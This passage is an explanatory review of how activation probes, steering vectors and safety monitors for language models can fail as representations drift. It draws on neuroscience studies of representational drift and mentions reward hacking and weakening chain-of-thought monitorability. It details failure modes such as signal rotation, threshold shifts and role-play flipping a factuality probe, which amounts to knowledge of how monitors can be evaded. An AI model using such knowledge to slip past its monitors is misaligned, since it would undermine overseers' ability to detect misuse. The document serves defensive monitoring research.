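# Do safety probes, steering vectors and activation monitors stay valid as a language model's representations change?

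## What probes, steering vectors and monitors assume

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to estimate some property, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is false. A steering vector is a direction in the space of activations that a developer adds, removes or limits to change what the model does. An activation monitor is a probe that runs in a live system and raises an alarm when its output crosses a threshold.

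Developers fit a probe, steering vector or monitor on one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and usually on short prompts. Later, a conversation may grow to the length of a book, a user may persuade the model to play a character, or the developer may release an update. Developers then have to check whether the tool still works, and the obvious checks miss some of the ways it can fail.

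Google DeepMind already uses probes to monitor for misuse in public versions of its Gemini model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them. Probes are appealing mostly because they add almost no computation, since the model has to compute its activations anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than a language model used as a monitor.

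The usual alternative is a second language model that reads the first one's actions and written reasoning. That reasoning is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties monitoring relies on are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's own researchers, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), expect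 written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models scale. The interpretability company Goodfire found, in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), that probes catch cases of reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) that monitors of written reasoning miss. Monitoring may therefore come to rely more on activations, and on an easily overlooked assumption about them.

### Activations and directions

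Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + A(ℓ) + F(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the token's vector as it enters layer ℓ, usually with thousands of entries. A(ℓ) is the output of the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and F(ℓ) is the output of a feed-forward network that works on each token separately. "The activation at layer 20" normally means one token's vector at that depth.

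A single entry of the activation vector x rarely means much on its own, but many concepts do seem to line up with a direction. This direction is a vector u of length 1 for which the dot product u·x is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. Braun (2025), whose thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reviews this work, lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the examples. The idea is an approximation, and for some behaviours a poor one. Braun tested steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality, and concluded that it becomes unreliable where a single direction does not capture the behaviour well. A direction can therefore be wrong even before the model's representations change.

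### From a direction to a monitor

To fit a probe, one collects activations x for examples with known labels y (1 if the property is present, 0 if not) and looks for weights w and an offset b. The probe gives each activation a score and turns the score into a probability:

s = w·x + b, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Logistic regression picks the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy, −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is large when the probe assigns a low probability to the right label. The vector w is the probe's direction, and the points with s = 0 form a flat boundary perpendicular to it. Dividing s by the length of w gives the signed distance from that boundary, which ranks examples in the same order as s.

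*Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes inside a live model, gives a typical small example. It used 2,000 public comments, half of them toxic, and fitted a logistic probe to the activations of GPT-2, a small older model, at the last token of each comment. On held-out comments, the probe reached an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85, depending on the layer. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

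The simplest steering vector needs no optimisation at all. Average the activations over examples that show a behaviour, average them over examples that do not, and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

While the model generates text, the developer replaces the activation x with x + αv at a chosen layer, where α sets the strength. To remove the direction, they subtract the activation's component along it, leaving x − (v̂·x)v̂, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. To limit the direction, they subtract only the part of the component that exceeds a cap. Contrastive activation addition, the method Braun studied, adds αv.

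The difference of means and the logistic w point the same way if the activations scatter equally in all directions around their two means. Otherwise, logistic regression tilts w away from the directions with more scatter. Either can be used for detection. Goodfire found its reward-hacking signal by taking a difference of means over simple made-up code examples.

A monitor must combine the scores of a prompt's tokens, s₁ … sₙ, into a single score S. Kramár and colleagues start with the average, S = (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n, and compare it with other rules. One rule computes a moving average along the text, mⱼ = ½sⱼ + ½mⱼ₋₁, and uses its highest value as S. Others use the highest token scores directly, or learn from the activations which tokens should count for more. The monitor flags the input if S exceeds a threshold τ, which the developer chooses using a separate set of examples.

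Text length alone can change S, even if no direction inside the model has changed, and the effect depends on the rule used to combine token scores. If S is an average, three harmful tokens are a tenth of the tokens averaged in a 30-token text but only a ten-thousandth in a 30,000-token text, so their effect on S shrinks. If S is the maximum, a longer text raises the chance that some harmless token will score high.

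### What has to stay the same

All of these tools assume that w, or v, keeps the meaning it had when it was fitted. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, calls this an "implicit contract" in which the monitor stays fixed and the representation it monitors must stay stable. If φ(t) is the activation that a text t produced at the time of fitting, and φ′(t) is the one it produces later, the deployed probe computes w·φ′(t) + b, with w and b still fitted to φ.

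*Undercurrent* stores each probe with a record of the layer, tensor type and token position that its developer used in training, so that the probe reads from the same place in the live system. This does not guarantee that the activations there still represent the same thing.

Changing context is one reason that probes, steering vectors and monitors may not stay valid. Through attention, a token's activation depends on everything before it, so the same sentence produces different vectors at the start of a chat and after fifty thousand tokens of code. Developers still have a good reason to fit probes on short prompts, because Kramár and colleagues found that training on long ones cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

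The role a model plays in a conversation is part of its context, but it should be treated separately because it has little to do with length. A few lines that cast the model as a mystic or a liar may be enough to change its representations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found large changes within a few turns and suggest that they come from the model playing a part that the conversation cues.

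A model's weights also change when developers fine-tune or quantise it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, often with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. Quantising stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Monitors often stay fixed through such updates, as Bakker and Louizos (2026) observe in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. Ordinary training does nothing to keep a signal along the same direction. If an early layer starts to write the signal along a new direction, later layers can adjust during the same training run so that the model behaves as before, but the probe does not adjust because it is not part of that training.

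Unlike a model update, a change of context leaves the later layers' weights unchanged. If a signal moves, it must either move to where those layers already read or change what the model does. This is one reason evidence about updates does not apply directly to long conversations, or vice versa.

### Four failures in one example

Suppose the activations of harmless and harmful prompts form two Gaussian clouds with variance 1 in every direction and centres 3 apart. The probe's direction, the unit vector w, points from the harmless centre to the harmful one, and its threshold is a score of zero, at the midpoint. Harmful prompts then score 1.5 on average and harmless ones −1.5. The difference between the scores of a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.98, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.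 At the threshold, the probe flags 93% of harmful prompts (its recall) and 7% of harmless ones.

If the signal rotates, the clouds stay 3 apart, but the line between their centres turns by an angle θ away from the old w. The probe measures only the separation along w, which is now 3cosθ, so AUROC becomes Φ(3cosθ/√2). At 60° it is 0.86, which many people would still call decent, and at 90° it is 0.5. At 120° it is 0.14, so harmless prompts mostly score higher than harmful ones, although the model separates the two as cleanly as before. The share of a steering vector's push that lies along the new direction also equals cosθ. It is half at 60° and zero at 90°, and past 90° the vector pushes the wrong way.

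Scores can also shift past the threshold even when the signal has not moved. If a change adds the same vector δ to every activation, every score moves by w·δ and the ranking stays the same. With a shift of −1.5, AUROC is still 0.98, but the harmful prompts' scores are now centred on the threshold, so recall falls from 93% to 50%. Steering can cause such a shift by accident, because adding αv at a layer moves every score from a probe at that layer by αw·v.

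Scores can also move upwards, as Shire and Kim (2026) show in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set a threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze it, and replaced the underlying model with an updated public version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. At those rates, a service with a million harmless prompts a day would have about 150,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. If harmless scores were Gaussian and kept their spread, an upward shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would be enough to cause this increase. Real updates also change the spread, and Shire and Kim needed both the shift and the change in spread to explain their results.

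A third possibility is that the clouds move together until the activations no longer distinguish harmful from harmless, in which case no choice of w or threshold will help.

A probe may also have measured a correlate of its target from the start. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a "factuality" direction on yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They then put the model in a conversation in which the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The first exchange weakened the separation between true and false answers, and after the next ones false answers scored as more factual than true ones. The model's encoding of truth may have reversed, but Lampinen and colleagues also suggest that the direction may have tracked which answer counts as correct behaviour at that point in the conversation, which after normal training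 is nearly always the true one. If so, the "factuality" label was wrong even before opposite day. They added opposite-day examples to the probe's training set before moving on to longer conversations.

### Telling the failures apart

A frozen probe stays unchanged while the model or its context changes. A refitted probe is the same kind of classifier trained again on new labeled activations. The comparison below uses the Gaussian example and assumes plenty of data for the refit.

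| Change | Frozen probe, AUROC | Frozen probe, recall at old threshold | Frozen probe, false alarms at old threshold | Refitted probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 93% | 7% | 0.98 |
| Signal rotates by 60° | 0.86 | 77% | 23% | 0.98 |
| Signal rotates by 90° | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0.98 |
| Signal rotates by 120° | 0.14 | 23% | 77% | 0.98 |
| All scores fall by 1.5 | 0.98 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.98 |
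| Half the separation disappears | 0.86 | 77% | 23% | 0.86 |
| All the separation disappears | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

A frozen probe gives identical figures throughout whether the signal rotates by 60° or loses half its separation, so testing that probe alone can show that something is wrong but not which change occurred. Refitting the probe distinguishes the two, because performance recovers fully after the rotation but not at all after the loss of separation. Duan made this comparison after fine-tuning and found that refitted probes regained most of the lost performance, which suggests that the signal had moved.

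For the shifted scores, by contrast, both AUROCs stay at 0.98, because AUROC uses no threshold and the refit only chooses a new offset b. Finding this failure requires counting alarms at the old threshold, as Shire and Kim did. Stored harmless prompts are enough to measure false alarms, but measuring recall requires labelled harmful prompts.

The table has no row for a probe that reads a correlate of the property instead of the property itself, because this case can look like most of the others. If the correlate's relation to the property reverses, as may have happened on opposite day, the frozen probe's AUROC drops to 0.02, the same as for a 180° rotation. If the correlate and the property become unrelated, AUROC is 0.5. In either case, a refitted probe will recover if the activations encode the property somewhere, and the result again looks like rotation.

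Better evidence comes from testing the original fit, before anything else has changed, on examples where the property and its likely correlates disagree. Goodfire ran a looser test, looking at which internet texts scored highest along its reward-hacking direction. These included a passage about computers built to perform well only during speed tests and another about an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. This supports the direction's name for those models at that time.

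A refitted probe can use anything that separates the new labels, so it may pick up a new correlate. If refitting fails, that shows only that no flat boundary separates the classes at that layer and token position. The signal may have moved to another layer, or it may now need a curved boundary. Searching more layers helps if the signal has moved. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of content filters, records activations at two token positions in all 32 layers. It tests whether a probe fitted on 200 plain-text examples still works, without refitting, on 200 encoded ones.

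## Recordings from brains: stable behaviour with changing neurons

Neuroscientists faced the problem of outdated probes long before AI developers did. They fit a decoder, their equivalent of a probe, to the activity of neurons recorded on one day. The decoder becomes less accurate on later days, although the animal performs its task as well as before. Neuroscientists use the term representational drift when the set of neurons that carries a piece of information gradually changes, without returning to its starting point, while behaviour stays the same.

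### Following the same neurons for weeks

To measure drift, researchers have to find the same cells again. Many use calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a protein that glows when they fire, and a microscope films hundreds of them at once. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex* to record from mouse posterior parietal cortex, an area that helps turn what the animal sees into movement. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze, where white or black walls at the start indicated whether to turn left or right at the end. Five mice that had already mastered the task repeated it for about a month. The researchers identified the cells separately for each day, matched them across days by position and neighbours, and checked the matches by eye.

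On a given day, about 29% of active neurons distinguished the two kinds of trial better than chance. Only about 2% did so on every day the researchers could find them. Most changes involved neurons gaining or losing a preference, and fewer than 5% of neurons reversed theirs. The population as a whole looked much the same each day, and a decoder refitted each day did about equally well.

Reversals were rare, which matters for a frozen decoder because a neuron that reverses its preference pushes the weighted sum the wrong way, while one that loses its preference only stops contributing. Decoders fitted on one day lost accuracy over the following weeks but stayed above chance, and they were more accurate with more neurons. In the earlier rotation example, this corresponds to the angle growing towards 90° without passing it.

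The change was more complete in the piriform cortex, the main olfactory area. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, used implanted electrodes to follow 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days, presenting the same few odours every eight days. A linear classifier trained on the first day was close to chance by the last. When it used only the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff, its accuracy fell from 74% to 33%, with chance at 25%. The population's response to an odour rotated by about 1.3° a day, and a fitted curve levelled off at 89.4°, where the old and new responses would be almost unrelated. Yet classifiers trained and tested on the same day lost little accuracy over the month, so the odours were still easy to tell apart, but from the activity of different neurons.

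The researchers made an odour important to mice by pairing it with a foot shock. The mice kept trying to escape from the odour, but its representation drifted about as fast as those of other odours. Daily exposure to an odour slowed drift from 0.9° to 0.4° a day, but only while the exposure continued.

Drift also occurs when the animal has nothing to learn or decide. Deitch, Rubin and Ziv (2021), in *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex*, analysed recordings from six visual areas in mice watching the same film clips. The recordings included nearly 60,000 neurons imaged in three sessions on different days. Responses to the same clips became less similar over minutes and over days. Much of the change was in how active each neuron was overall, and the moments of the film it responded to changed only modestly.

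The relations between population patterns stayed stable, so two moments of the film that produced similar patterns in one session also produced similar patterns in another. If a code keeps this geometry as it drifts, the new code can in principle be rotated back onto the old one. In the piriform cortex, however, the geometry also drifted.

### What a fixed decoder loses

Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, reanalysed the parietal recordings to estimate how much accuracy a fixed readout would lose and how much adjustment would preserve it. Their decoder estimates the mouse's position, speed or heading as a weighted sum, w·x, where x is the activity of the recorded neurons at one moment and w is the set of weights. A single downstream neuron could compute roughly the same sum, with its synapses as the weights. When the decoder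 was fitted and tested on the same day, its average position error was 47 cm in a maze 4.5 m long, compared with about 1.5 m by chance.

The error of a decoder fitted to one day's data grew with the number of days between fitting and testing. This is partly because many different sets of weights work about equally well on a single day, and fitting to that day alone doesn't favour the ones that will keep working. As few as 10 neurons could give a good estimate, but the best 10 soon changed. No more than 1% of neurons stayed among the most useful tenth throughout.

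Rule and colleagues fitted one decoder to excerpts from all the days together. For each mouse, they used 101 to 146 neurons recorded in 7 to 10 sessions over 7 to 15 days. This decoder performed slightly but significantly worse than decoders fitted separately to each day. It performed much better than the same kind of decoder on simulated data in which the code drifted at random and one-day decoders went out of date at the same rate. Real drift must therefore partly spare the directions that the readout depends on.

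Some of the drift occurs along the directions that encode position. Rule and colleagues measured how closely drift aligned with different directions of neural activity, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Drift scored 0.36 against the directions in which activity varies from trial to trial, and 0.15 against those that encode position, where random drift would rarely exceed 0.1. They conclude that drift will eventually make any readout with fixed weights fail.

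The all-days decoder was also trained on data from every day on which it was tested. Its performance therefore shows that good fixed weights existed, but not that anyone could have found them on the first day. Schoonover and colleagues ran a harder test in the piriform cortex, training on several days and testing on others. Adding training days did not improve performance. A probe trained on many contexts to make it robust needs the same kind of test, on contexts left out of its training set.

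To find out how much a readout would have to change, Rule and colleagues fitted separate weights w(d) for each day d, with a penalty on changes from one day to the next. With y(d) for the mouse's true position, speed or heading, they minimised

(1 − λ) Σ |y(d) − w(d)·x(d)|² + λ Σ |w(d+1) − w(d)|²

When λ is 0, each day gets its own best decoder, and as λ approaches 1, the solution approaches a single fixed decoder. At intermediate values of λ, weight changes of about 12–25% per session were enough to come close to the daily decoders.

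That calculation has the benefit of hindsight, because it uses all the days at once. Rule and colleagues also tried a simple learning rule that works forwards in time, correcting each weight after every prediction in proportion to the error and to that neuron's activity:

w ← w + η(y − w·x)x

Here η sets the size of the correction. With weight changes of about 10% a day, this rule kept up with the drift, and in one mouse its error was within 3% of the all-days decoder's. Matching that accuracy on the randomly drifting simulated data required weight changes of 93% a day. Larger populations needed smaller changes, under 4% a day for 1,238 neurons pooled from several mice. Rule and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because a real cortical neuron has at least ten times as many inputs as they had recorded neurons.

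The rule needs the right answer, y, at every step, much as refitting a probe needs labels. Rule and colleagues hypothesize that brain circuits have error signals that could serve this purpose.

### Steadier activity in the motor system

Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, recorded from monkeys that made the same reaching movements for up to two years. Their electrodes picked up about a hundred neurons at a time, and these neurons changed over the months, so decoders of the raw signals degraded badly. However, a few patterns shared across the population account for most of the activity. The researchers reduced each day's motor cortex recordings to 10 such patterns and looked for the linear map that best matched one day's patterns to another's.

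In one monkey, activity on different days matched 93% as well with the map as activity in two blocks of trials on the same day, compared with 38% without the map. A decoder fitted to the mapped activity on one day predicted hand movements on other days almost as well as a new decoder. Mapping activity between days is one of the ideas behind recalibrating brain–computer interfaces, though finding the map requires new recordings of the same movements.

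Gallego and colleagues recorded from different neurons as time went on, so the individual cells may not have changed at all, and the results don't establish that motor neurons drift around a stable core. Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*, demonstrated this ambiguity with artificial neural networks that all produced the same output. Units kept their activity patterns from session to session in some networks but not in others, yet after alignment the shared patterns looked stable in both groups.

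They then followed single neurons for weeks in six rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The neurons were in motor cortex or the striatum, a deeper structure that the rats need for this skill. Most of their firing patterns persisted. The similarity between a neuron's patterns on different days decayed with an estimated time constant of about 75 days in motor cortex and 103 days in the striatum, extrapolating to long recordings. The striatum result is more informative, because rats can perform the learned movement without motor cortex.

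*Learning continually with representational drift*, a review by van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), cites other examples of stable codes in bats flying fixed routes and in the face-selective neurons of monkeys, which can keep their preferences for months. According to the review, drift is fastest in the hippocampus, a region central to memory, and slower in areas closer to the senses and muscles. The piriform cortex, which processes smell, is an obvious exception.

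### How much of the drift is real

If researchers mistake a cell for its neighbour a week later, the neuron will seem to have changed its preference, which looks like drift. Schoonover and colleagues found that a neuron's electrical waveform had a median correlation of 0.97 with its own waveform 32 days earlier, against 0.31 with those of other neurons. Their comparison of familiar and unfamiliar odours is more convincing. In the same neurons and sessions, responses to familiar odours drifted less than half as fast as responses to unfamiliar ones, whereas a tracking error should have affected both equally.

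Changes in behaviour are harder to rule out as a cause of apparent drift. Sadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, argue that changes in behavioural state, including arousal, contribute to the drift that others have measured in mouse visual recordings. Arousal strongly affects neural activity, so if a mouse is drowsier in the second session, a comparison that considers only the film will count the resulting difference as drift.

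Deitch and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Running speed and pupil size, a sign of arousal, fell slightly over the first few showings of a film, but responses still diverged when the researchers excluded those showings. Excluding them controls for the early drop in arousal, but not for every later fluctuation. Schoonover and colleagues argue that arousal goes up and down, whereas the responses they recorded kept moving further from where they began.

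The results from Jensen and colleagues limit that argument, because a slow fluctuation can look like a trend in a short recording. Neurons that they followed for longer appeared more stable. Some of the remaining drift was also associated with small changes in how the rats moved. A rat's neurons tended to change their firing patterns more from one day to the next when its forelimb movements changed more, with an average correlation of 0.30 in the striatum and 0.25 in motor cortex. A simulation with a fixed relation between firing and movement gave similar correlations.

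In parietal cortex, changes in behaviour do not seem to fully explain the changes in neural activity. Driscoll and colleagues modelled each neuron's activity using the mouse's running, its position in the maze, the type of trial and the rewards. A model fitted on one day predicted activity well on neighbouring days, but after several weeks it was no better than a model without any of this information, because the relation between activity and behaviour had changed.

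Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a much larger study, *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*. They imaged more than 110,000 neurons in six mice over 47 days as the animals moved through a figure-8 maze. The similarity between sessions decayed with a time constant of 9.5 sessions, or about a month. The time constant rose to 11.4 sessions after they removed what position, speed, acceleration and force could explain. The behaviour they measured therefore accounts for only a small part of the drift, though they did not measure arousal. Both sides are probably right about some of the data, and the share of drift due to behaviour probably differs between brain areas and tasks.

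### Whether downstream areas adjust

None of these studies measured the synapses that carry signals from the drifting neurons to other brain areas. A failed decoder shows that a fixed weighted sum of the recorded neurons becomes inaccurate. The brain's readout may use other neurons or other weights, and it may not have changed.

Behaviour may not depend on the brain area whose responses drift. The olfactory bulb, where responses to odours stay stable for months, sends signals to several areas besides the piriform cortex, and Schoonover and colleagues accept that the brain may not use the piriform cortex to identify odours. There is stronger evidence that behaviour depends on the parietal cortex. When Driscoll and colleagues silenced it, performance fell from about 85% correct to just above chance, even weeks after the mice had learned the task, though they caution that silencing one area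 can disturb others.

A decoder may also be a poor substitute for the brain's own readout. Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, simulated 2,592 neurons with fixed synapses but changing excitability (how readily each neuron fires). Because the neurons inhibit one another, when one went quiet its neighbours took over part of its role, which changed what they responded to most. Decoders fitted at one time did poorly at other times, much as in real recordings, while the network's built-in readout remained accurate.

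In that simulation, the decoder was fitted to the distribution of activity at one time, while the weights the network relied on did not change. Haimerl and Machens predict that, if excitability is the cause, each neuron's preference will shift only within limits, whereas in their simulation of changing synapses it could shift without limit. Long recordings could therefore help decide between the two explanations.

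If downstream areas do adjust, the way neurons drift may help them. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, reanalysed parietal and visual recordings and found that some neurons keep a preference for days and then suddenly jump to another. A jump is easier to distinguish from noise than a gradual change, so a downstream area could in principle correct for it without access to the right answer. No one yet knows whether any area does this.

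Peters and colleagues come closest to observing several brain areas change together. The four regions they imaged drifted at similar rates, and when one changed more than usual in a session, the others tended to as well. The areas may be adjusting to one another, or something else may be acting on all four. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to track the connections between areas as well as the activity of the cells.

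## Theory: how a readout can survive a drifting code

A simple readout, such as a downstream neuron, a later layer or a probe, computes a weighted sum w·x of the activity x. If drift changes the activity by Δx while w stays fixed, the sum changes by w·Δx. Behaviour that depends on this sum can stay the same if w·Δx is zero, or if w changes to compensate for the drift.

### Drift in the null space

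The changes for which w·Δx = 0 make up the null space of w. If a readout adds the activity of two neurons, for example, the sum stays the same when one falls by 3 units and the other rises by 3. With 1,000 neurons, the null space of a single readout has 999 dimensions, and 50 independent readouts still leave 950 dimensions in which the code can change without affecting any of them.

Random drift eventually causes noticeable readout errors, although for a long time it may seem to stay in the null space. Suppose the activity has 1,000 dimensions, and each changes at every step by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. Because random steps partly cancel, 10,000 of them typically move each dimension by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, and the activity as a whole by √1,000, or about 32. Only movement along w changes the readout, so if w has length 1, the typical error is about 1. This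 error is small compared with 32, but nothing corrects it, and it grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 2 after 40,000 steps and 10 after a million.

An error of 1 matters more when the signal is small. In the earlier example, where harmful and harmless prompts were 3 units apart, that error would either cut recall from 93% to 69% or raise false alarms from 7% to 31%, depending on its direction.

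A large population can therefore change a lot while a readout stays fairly accurate, even if nothing protects the readout. To show that something protects it, researchers have to compare the drift with a random walk, as Rule and colleagues did for the parietal cortex. In three of four mice, they reproduced the performance of a single decoder fitted to all days by limiting simulated drift to between 14 and 26 dimensions, about a fifth of the total.

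*Stability through plasticity* (Natrajan and Fitzgerald, 2025) models drift that stays entirely within the null space. Its network has stable inputs and a fixed linear readout. The weights from the inputs to the drifting neurons change at random, but only in ways that leave the readout's output unchanged. Each neuron is silent below one threshold and saturates above another. If E neurons are between the two thresholds and there are N readouts, the activity can drift in E − N dimensions. Because the model allows only these changes, it assumes a stable readout rather than demonstrating one. A real circuit would need an error signal to correct every random step that left the null space.

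### Readouts that change with the code

With an error signal, the readout can change too. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed a network with two linear layers. An input u produces hidden activity x = W₁u and output y = W₂x. Take any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output is

W₂Q⁻¹QW₁u = W₂W₁u,

exactly as before, although the hidden activity has changed from x to Qx. By moving through such weight settings in small random steps, a network can change its hidden code continuously without changing its output. The code need not even resemble the task. In one network that sorted items into a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task.

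An external probe with weights p does not receive the compensating Q⁻¹, so its score changes from p·x to p·Qx. If Q is a rotation, this is the rotation failure described at the start.

If the network's weights are as small as possible overall, Q can only rotate or reflect the code, which preserves all distances and angles between representations. Braun and colleagues also found that robustness to noise in the weights restricts the geometry, but robustness to noisy inputs and low error on new data do not. So two versions of a model can do equally well on a benchmark even if no simple rotation maps one code onto the other.

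Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, simulated a readout that keeps learning. They trained networks with Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise:

dΘ/dt = −∇L(Θ) − (T/σ²)Θ + η(t)

Θ stands for all the weights, L is the error on the training examples, and η(t) is random noise whose strength depends on T. The middle term keeps the weights from growing too large. At first the gradient dominates and the error falls to nearly zero. Then the gradient is about as weak as the noise, and the weights wander among settings that fit the training data. The hidden weights keep changing, but the output weights continually realign with them, so the network stays accurate.

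A comparison simulation froze the output weights at a time t₀ during this second phase and let the hidden weights drift at random. The error on new examples rose substantially, but it stayed small in the network that kept learning.

In this comparison, freezing the readout also stops the hidden weights from learning. If they had kept learning, the gradient would have pushed them back towards a code that the frozen readout could use. The simulation therefore shows that some part of the network needs a corrective signal, but that part need not be the readout. An external probe on a model in training differs from both simulated readouts, because the hidden layers keep learning from the model's output errors but not from the probe's errors.

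In a measurement closer to this situation, Li and colleagues recorded the hidden activity for every training example as a network with one hidden layer kept learning, and found the dominant pattern in that activity. The pattern consists of a direction v(t) in the space of neurons and how strongly each example activates it. The activation strengths stayed closely aligned with the correct labels, while v(t) gradually drifted away from its earlier directions. A probe fixed along v(t₀) would have picked up a signal proportional to v(t₀)·v(t), which shrinks as v(t) drifts. Refitting the probe would have recovered the lost signal.

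A readout that adjusts to drift usually needs a target signal, but unlabelled activity can reduce the number of weights it has to learn. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (Godin and Thivierge, 2026) proposes a rule that first uses unlabelled activity to find the few directions in which activity varies most. The readout then uses a target signal to learn weights for those directions alone. In the paper's default network of 100 neurons and three directions, the readout learns three weights for each output instead of 100. The paper's analysis shows that the error stays bounded under drift, provided the main directions change slowly enough for the rule to track them.

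### Compensating without labels

Micou and O’Leary go further with a decoder that receives labels only on the first day. Their proposal builds on the sudden jumps in preference described in the previous section. On each later day, the decoder estimates the neurons' new preferences θ by maximising

log g(X, θ) + Σᵢ log f(θᵢ, θ̂ᵢ)

The first term measures how well θ explains which neurons were active together in that day's recording, X. The second measures how plausible each neuron's change is, given the previous day's estimate θ̂ᵢ. The decoder needs both terms because if every neuron's preferred direction turned by 30°, the same neurons would still be active together, and correlations alone could not reveal the change.

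The simulations covered gradual drift, in which every neuron's preference moves a little each day, and sudden drift, in which a few neurons switch to entirely new preferences and the rest keep theirs. To make the two comparable, both drift rates were set so that a fixed decoder would come within 5% of chance after the same expected number of days. The adaptive decoder stayed accurate long after the fixed one had failed, and did better with sudden drift. When only a few neurons change, the decoder can use the others as reference points to work out the new preferences. Larger populations also help, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of neurons.

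The "robust readout" in the paper's title uses a decoder that changes its weights every day. A fixed decoder eventually fails under either kind of drift. The evidence that brains favour jumps is weak. In a fit to the recordings, jumps accounted for 74% of changes in parietal cortex and 58% in visual cortex, but the difference could be due to chance, and the animals were performing different tasks. Micou and O'Leary call the comparison preliminary.

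This kind of unlabelled correction would suit developers, who have far more unlabelled activations than labelled examples of misuse. However, ordinary gradient descent makes small changes to many weights, which is more likely to cause gradual drift, the kind that is harder to correct. Micou and O'Leary suggest that concentrating updates on fewer weights might make the changes easier for readouts to correct, but they did not test this.

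### Why codes drift

Most theories of drift start from the fact that many different weight settings solve a task equally well. Training keeps adjusting the weights after performance stops improving, because each update depends on a random sample of experience. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) separates this movement into two parts. Later updates correct any movement away from the set of good solutions, but movement along the set doesn't affect performance, so it goes uncorrected and accumulates as a random walk.

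Under this account, drift does not tend towards any particular solution. *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization* instead attributes drift to learning's tendency to favour some solutions over others that perform equally well. In machine learning, the noise in gradient descent tends to move a network towards flatter regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on its error. This drift should have a consistent direction until the network reaches such a region. Pashakhanloo's calculations apply after that, when only random movement remains.

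Random movement can also have a consistent direction at first, if most of the available solutions are of one kind. In Natrajan and Fitzgerald's simulations, most solutions had few neurons responding at intermediate levels, with the rest silent or saturated. The share of neurons responding at intermediate levels fell and then levelled off, but which neurons did so kept changing. The resulting codes were more robust to changes in the weights, because small changes in input do not affect a silent or saturated neuron. For the same reason, these neurons have no gradient, so the network had more trouble learning new tasks.

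Pashakhanloo looks for the source of the noise and finds that inputs irrelevant to the task can supply it. One of his examples is a network that learns to represent the m most variable dimensions of an n-dimensional input and ignores the rest. Write each input as u = r + q, where r is the part the network represents and q the part it ignores. Once the network has learned the task, an input changes its weights W by

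ΔW = ηWrqᵀ,

where η is the learning rate. The change is zero if either part is missing. Most real inputs contain both, so the network keeps receiving small disturbances from material that it has learned to ignore. In the simplest case, where represented dimensions have variance 1 and ignored ones a much smaller variance λ, the code rotates at a rate

D ≈ η³λ²(m − 1)(n − m)/8

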